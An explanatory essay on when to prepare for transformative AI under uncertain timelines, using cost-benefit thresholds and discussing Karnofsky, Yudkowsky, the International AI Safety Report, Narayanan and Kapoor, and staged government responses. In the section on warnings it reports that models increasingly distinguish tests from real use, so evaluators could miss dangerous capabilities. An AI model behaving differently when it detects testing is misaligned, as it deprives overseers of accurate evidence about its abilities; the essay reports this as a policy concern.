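In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. The companies had not shown that the models would help anyone do so. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the year's main developments. The decision to add safeguards clearly met a practical burden of proof without meeting an evidential one, and the same can be true of a decision to prepare for TAI.

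### When preparing is worth its cost

Suppose a measure costs *C* and would avert a loss of *L* if TAI arrives by a certain date. If *p* is the probability that it does, the measure averts a loss of *pL* on average. Preparing is therefore worth the cost when *pL* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*L*.

The next table compares two measures that would avert the same loss.

| | Cheap measure | Costly measure |
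|---|---|---|
| Cost | 1 | 20 |
| Loss averted if TAI arrives in time | 50 | 50 |
| Threshold | 2% | 40% |
| Average gain if *p* is 10% | 4 | −15 |
| Average gain if *p* is 50% | 24 | 5 |

Karnofsky's forecast of at least 10% by 2036 is enough to justify the cheap measure, but 10% is far too low for the costly one. Someone who goes no further than Davidson's 8% prior should make the same two choices, as should anyone whose estimate is between 2% and 40%. Arguing about whether the right figure is 8% or 30% would therefore be a waste of time for these measures.

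*L* is only the loss that the measure would avert, which can be much smaller than the harm people fear. If TAI has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a disaster with a loss of 1,000, and the measure would prevent half of such disasters, *L* is 50. Two people who agree on a timeline can therefore disagree about the measure if one thinks disaster is less likely or doubts that the measure would work.

### Acting before the experts agree

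Karnofsky thinks the stakes are too high to wait for expert consensus. He worries that the arrival of transformative AI could resemble a slower, higher-stakes version of the Covid pandemic, in which the best analyses pointed to something big but institutions had no routine for dealing with it. He also argues that if greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and there were no field of climate science, it would be a bad idea to wait decades for one to form before cutting emissions.

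The climate comparison is a little too favourable to Karnofsky, because his readers already know that emissions warm the planet, and nobody knows as much about when TAI will arrive. The lack of consensus is a reason to lower *p*, but it doesn't change the threshold. It would rule out the cheap measure only if it cut Karnofsky's 10% to less than 2%. The costly measure fails even at 10%, so his argument supports acting now but doesn't show that every proposed action is worthwhile.

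He accepts that acting without a consensus carries some risk of self-delusion. He wants people to search for flaws as far as is practical, and then to act if they find only general worries about insularity.

### How much warning to count on

A third option is to wait for clearer evidence, which works only if the evidence comes early enough. Yudkowsky advises against counting on more than two years' warning, or even that much without watching the signs closely. If a measure takes five years to put in place, following this advice means starting it before the signs are clear. He isn't forecasting that TAI is two years away.

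Bengio and colleagues call the general problem the "evidence dilemma". AI capabilities improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Policymakers may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Bengio and colleagues think AI progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its present rate or accelerate dramatically. They make no policy recommendations.

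A government can ease the dilemma by paying for part of a measure now and the rest only if a warning comes. Suppose it spends 1 on planning the costly measure and would spend the other 19 after a warning. Suppose a warning comes in 80% of cases when TAI is on its way and 5% of cases when it isn't. A warning then has a Bayes factor of 16 and raises the probability of TAI from 10% to 64%, which is enough to justify spending the rest. On average, this plan costs about 3.4 and averts a loss of 4, whereas spending all 20 immediately would produce a net loss of 15.

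The plan fails if warnings are unreliable. If they come in only 40% of cases in which TAI is coming, the plan costs 2.6 on average and averts a loss of only 2. This is a real danger, since Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testers could miss dangerous capabilities. A warning is also useless if it comes too late for the government to finish the work.

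Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, recommend this kind of advance preparation. The 22 authors include Davidson and researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic. In an intelligence explosion, AI would speed up its own development so much that years of progress would take months. The authors describe the evidence for this as preliminary and sometimes mixed. They argue that governments should prepare responses beforehand and activate them as evidence emerges, because an explosion would outpace normal policymaking. Their first priority is to make AI companies report how much of their research AI is doing, a relatively light requirement that would also improve the warnings on which more burdensome measures depend.

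The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* proposes two triggers for reconsidering a forecast of late arrival: AI that can complete software projects of several weeks by itself, and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. According to Anthropic figures that Chan and colleagues cite, AI completed 1% of the company's research and development with only high-level human supervision in March 2026 and 26% in August. If that is a fair measure, one company got about halfway to the second trigger in five months. A government that waits for the trigger to start planning could have very little time left.

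### Measures that pay whether or not the forecast is right

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor want policy to depend as little as possible on disputed forecasts. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that governments should concentrate on *resilience*, the capacity to limit harm when something unexpected happens. They expect AI to spread slowly, as earlier technologies did, but many of their recommendations would help even if it doesn't. These include technical expertise in government, early warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection.

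The threshold formula shows the appeal of such measures. If a measure brings a benefit *B* whether or not TAI arrives, it is worth its cost when

*p* > (*C* − *B*)/*L*.

Suppose a measure costs 20 and brings a benefit of 50 if TAI arrives. It is worth taking if the probability of TAI is above 40%. If it also brings a benefit of 15 whether or not TAI arrives, the threshold falls to 10%. If that second benefit is more than 20, the measure is worth taking even if TAI never arrives. Better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, for instance, also protects against bioterrorists who don't use AI.

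They contrast resilience with *nonproliferation*, which means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI, for example by requiring licences or banning models that anyone can download. If AI is a normal technology, these policies do harm by concentrating the market in a few companies. If the costly measure would do additional harm of 10 should TAI not arrive, its threshold rises from 40% to 50%.

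Narayanan and Kapoor add in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that nonproliferation would achieve little. Nuclear controls required decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, despite the advantage that a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and Narayanan and Kapoor think restrictions can delay the wide availability of similar capabilities by a few months at most. A measure that does more harm than it prevents isn't worthwhile, even if TAI is certain. However, a few months could greatly help people repairing software or stockpiling vaccines, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that testing models before release could give defenders useful time.

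They concede that resilience is hard to put into practice because it requires many agencies, firms and local bodies to work together, which the US federal government is not good at organising. They had yet to see concrete federal action even on transparency and auditing, where people with opposing views of AI agree.

### Can anyone use the threshold without a reliable probability?

Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the kind of calculation behind the threshold. Insurers can base probabilities on past car accidents and poker players can derive them from the rules, but AI risk has neither a useful reference class nor a precise model. Estimates often differ by orders of magnitude, and people are unsure whether some policies would help or hurt. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't see how to quantify the harm of restricting people's freedom because of a controversial belief that reasonable people can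 reject.

Even a government that refuses to state a probability is acting as if *p* were below 2% when it accepts the figures for the cheap measure but turns the measure down. Widely differing estimates also lead to the same decision if they are all on the same side of the threshold. The objection is much stronger for costly and coercive measures, where some estimates are above the threshold and others below it. The formula doesn't determine whose estimate should count, and people who will lose some of their freedom are entitled to a justification they could accept.

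Some of Narayanan and Kapoor's own advice also depends on a probability. They recommend promoting competition and open models, while admitting that this could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. If, for example, the policy gains 5 when AI is a normal technology and loses 50 when it isn't, it is worthwhile only if the probability that AI isn't normal is below about 9%. They advise governments to pursue such policies cautiously and be ready to change course.

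They call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals its makers didn't intend, a *speculative* risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. More measurements resolved the uncertainty. This is a good argument for paying for research before anything more expensive, but the astronomers had seven years before the possible impact. If AI researchers can't settle the question before they build the system, people will have to act on an unresolved estimate, like the early one for YR4.

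### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

The probability needed to justify acting falls as the stakes rise. If a measure costs $1 and would avert a loss of $10 billion, a probability of just over 1 in 10 billion is enough. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* raises the objection that this reasoning lets people defend almost any spending on precaution by pointing to a remote but large enough catastrophe.

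The objection applies to people who give TAI a negligible chance of arriving soon but would spend heavily because so many future lives are at stake. It does not apply to the cheap measure, which is justified at a probability of 2% even if the loss it would avert is only 50 times its cost. Most of the forecasts in dispute are well above 2%.

One could ignore every probability below some limit, such as 1 in 1,000, but the result would depend on how one divides up the risk. If TAI has a 1% chance of arriving in the next 20 years, spread evenly, the chance in each year is 1 in 2,000. Someone who considered one year at a time would therefore ignore a risk that they would count over the full 20 years.

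A better response is to count the small chances on both sides. If a measure has a one in a billion chance of preventing a catastrophe and the same chance of causing one equally bad, the two cancel out and only the burden of carrying it out remains. This is a practical concern because Narayanan and Kapoor think nonproliferation could make catastrophic risks worse. With probabilities this small, nobody is likely to know which is larger.

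Many people claim enormous stakes for their own cause, and Karnofsky acknowledges that most of them must be wrong. He says the question is whether the case for TAI has better arguments or more trustworthy people behind it, and he leaves readers to judge. If they find the case no better than those for other causes, its large stakes are no reason to favour it.

### The cost of false alarms

People who act at a low threshold will usually have prepared for something that doesn't happen. If the probability is exactly 2%, this happens 49 times out of 50, and the benefit in the remaining case offsets the expense of preparing every time. But each false alarm may also make the public less willing to listen to the next one. If this damage is four times the expense of the cheap measure, the measure's threshold rises from 2% to about 9%. Karnofsky's 10% would then justify taking it, but Davidson's 8%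 would not.

How much a false alarm damages credibility probably depends on what people said beforehand. A forecaster who gave TAI a 10% chance by 2036 has not made an obvious mistake if it doesn't arrive by then, though the public may remember only the date. A measure that is useful even without TAI does less damage to credibility, since people still benefit from what they paid for.

Pushing for a costly measure can cause damage before anyone knows whether the forecast was right. Narayanan and Kapoor say that opposition to the AI safety movement coalesced during the 2024 debate over a California AI safety bill. Some opponents were companies protecting their interests, but many others thought the government was exceeding its authority on the basis of premises they did not share. This is limited evidence, because Narayanan and Kapoor are sceptics themselves and rely partly on their own experience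 of the debate.

### Two ways of being wrong

The loss from wrongly expecting TAI to arrive late differs from the loss from wrongly expecting it early. With the cheap measure, failing to prepare when TAI arrives loses 49, after subtracting the money saved, while preparing needlessly loses 1. With the costly measure, the losses are 30 and 20. The threshold is the loss from needless preparation divided by the sum of the two losses, which again gives 2% and 40%. Because the threshold already accounts for the difference between the losses, a forecaster who moves her dates earlier "to be safe" before applying it counts that difference twice.

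People may also misjudge how the harm from failing to prepare compares with the harm from excessive caution. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* points out that the first would be vivid and easy to blame on someone, whereas the second is spread out, and nobody can count the innovations that researchers never pursued. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software and proposed giving itself access to private messages, because it feared that encryption would help criminals. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled these restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. If the restrictions had stayed, few people would have known that they were missing these services.

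Expecting TAI early can also distort the choice between kinds of preparation. A programme that takes 15 years to train specialists is useless if TAI arrives in five, but may be the best investment if TAI arrives in 30. Someone who plans only for early arrival would cancel the programme, even though Karnofsky's 2021 forecast implied up to a 90% chance that it would finish in time.

Forecasts that TAI will arrive early can help bring that about by attracting money and talent to AI. Chan and colleagues warn that a state which expects a rival to gain a decisive military lead through AI might threaten or attack that rival first. Acting on the forecast in this way could do great harm even if TAI were still decades away.
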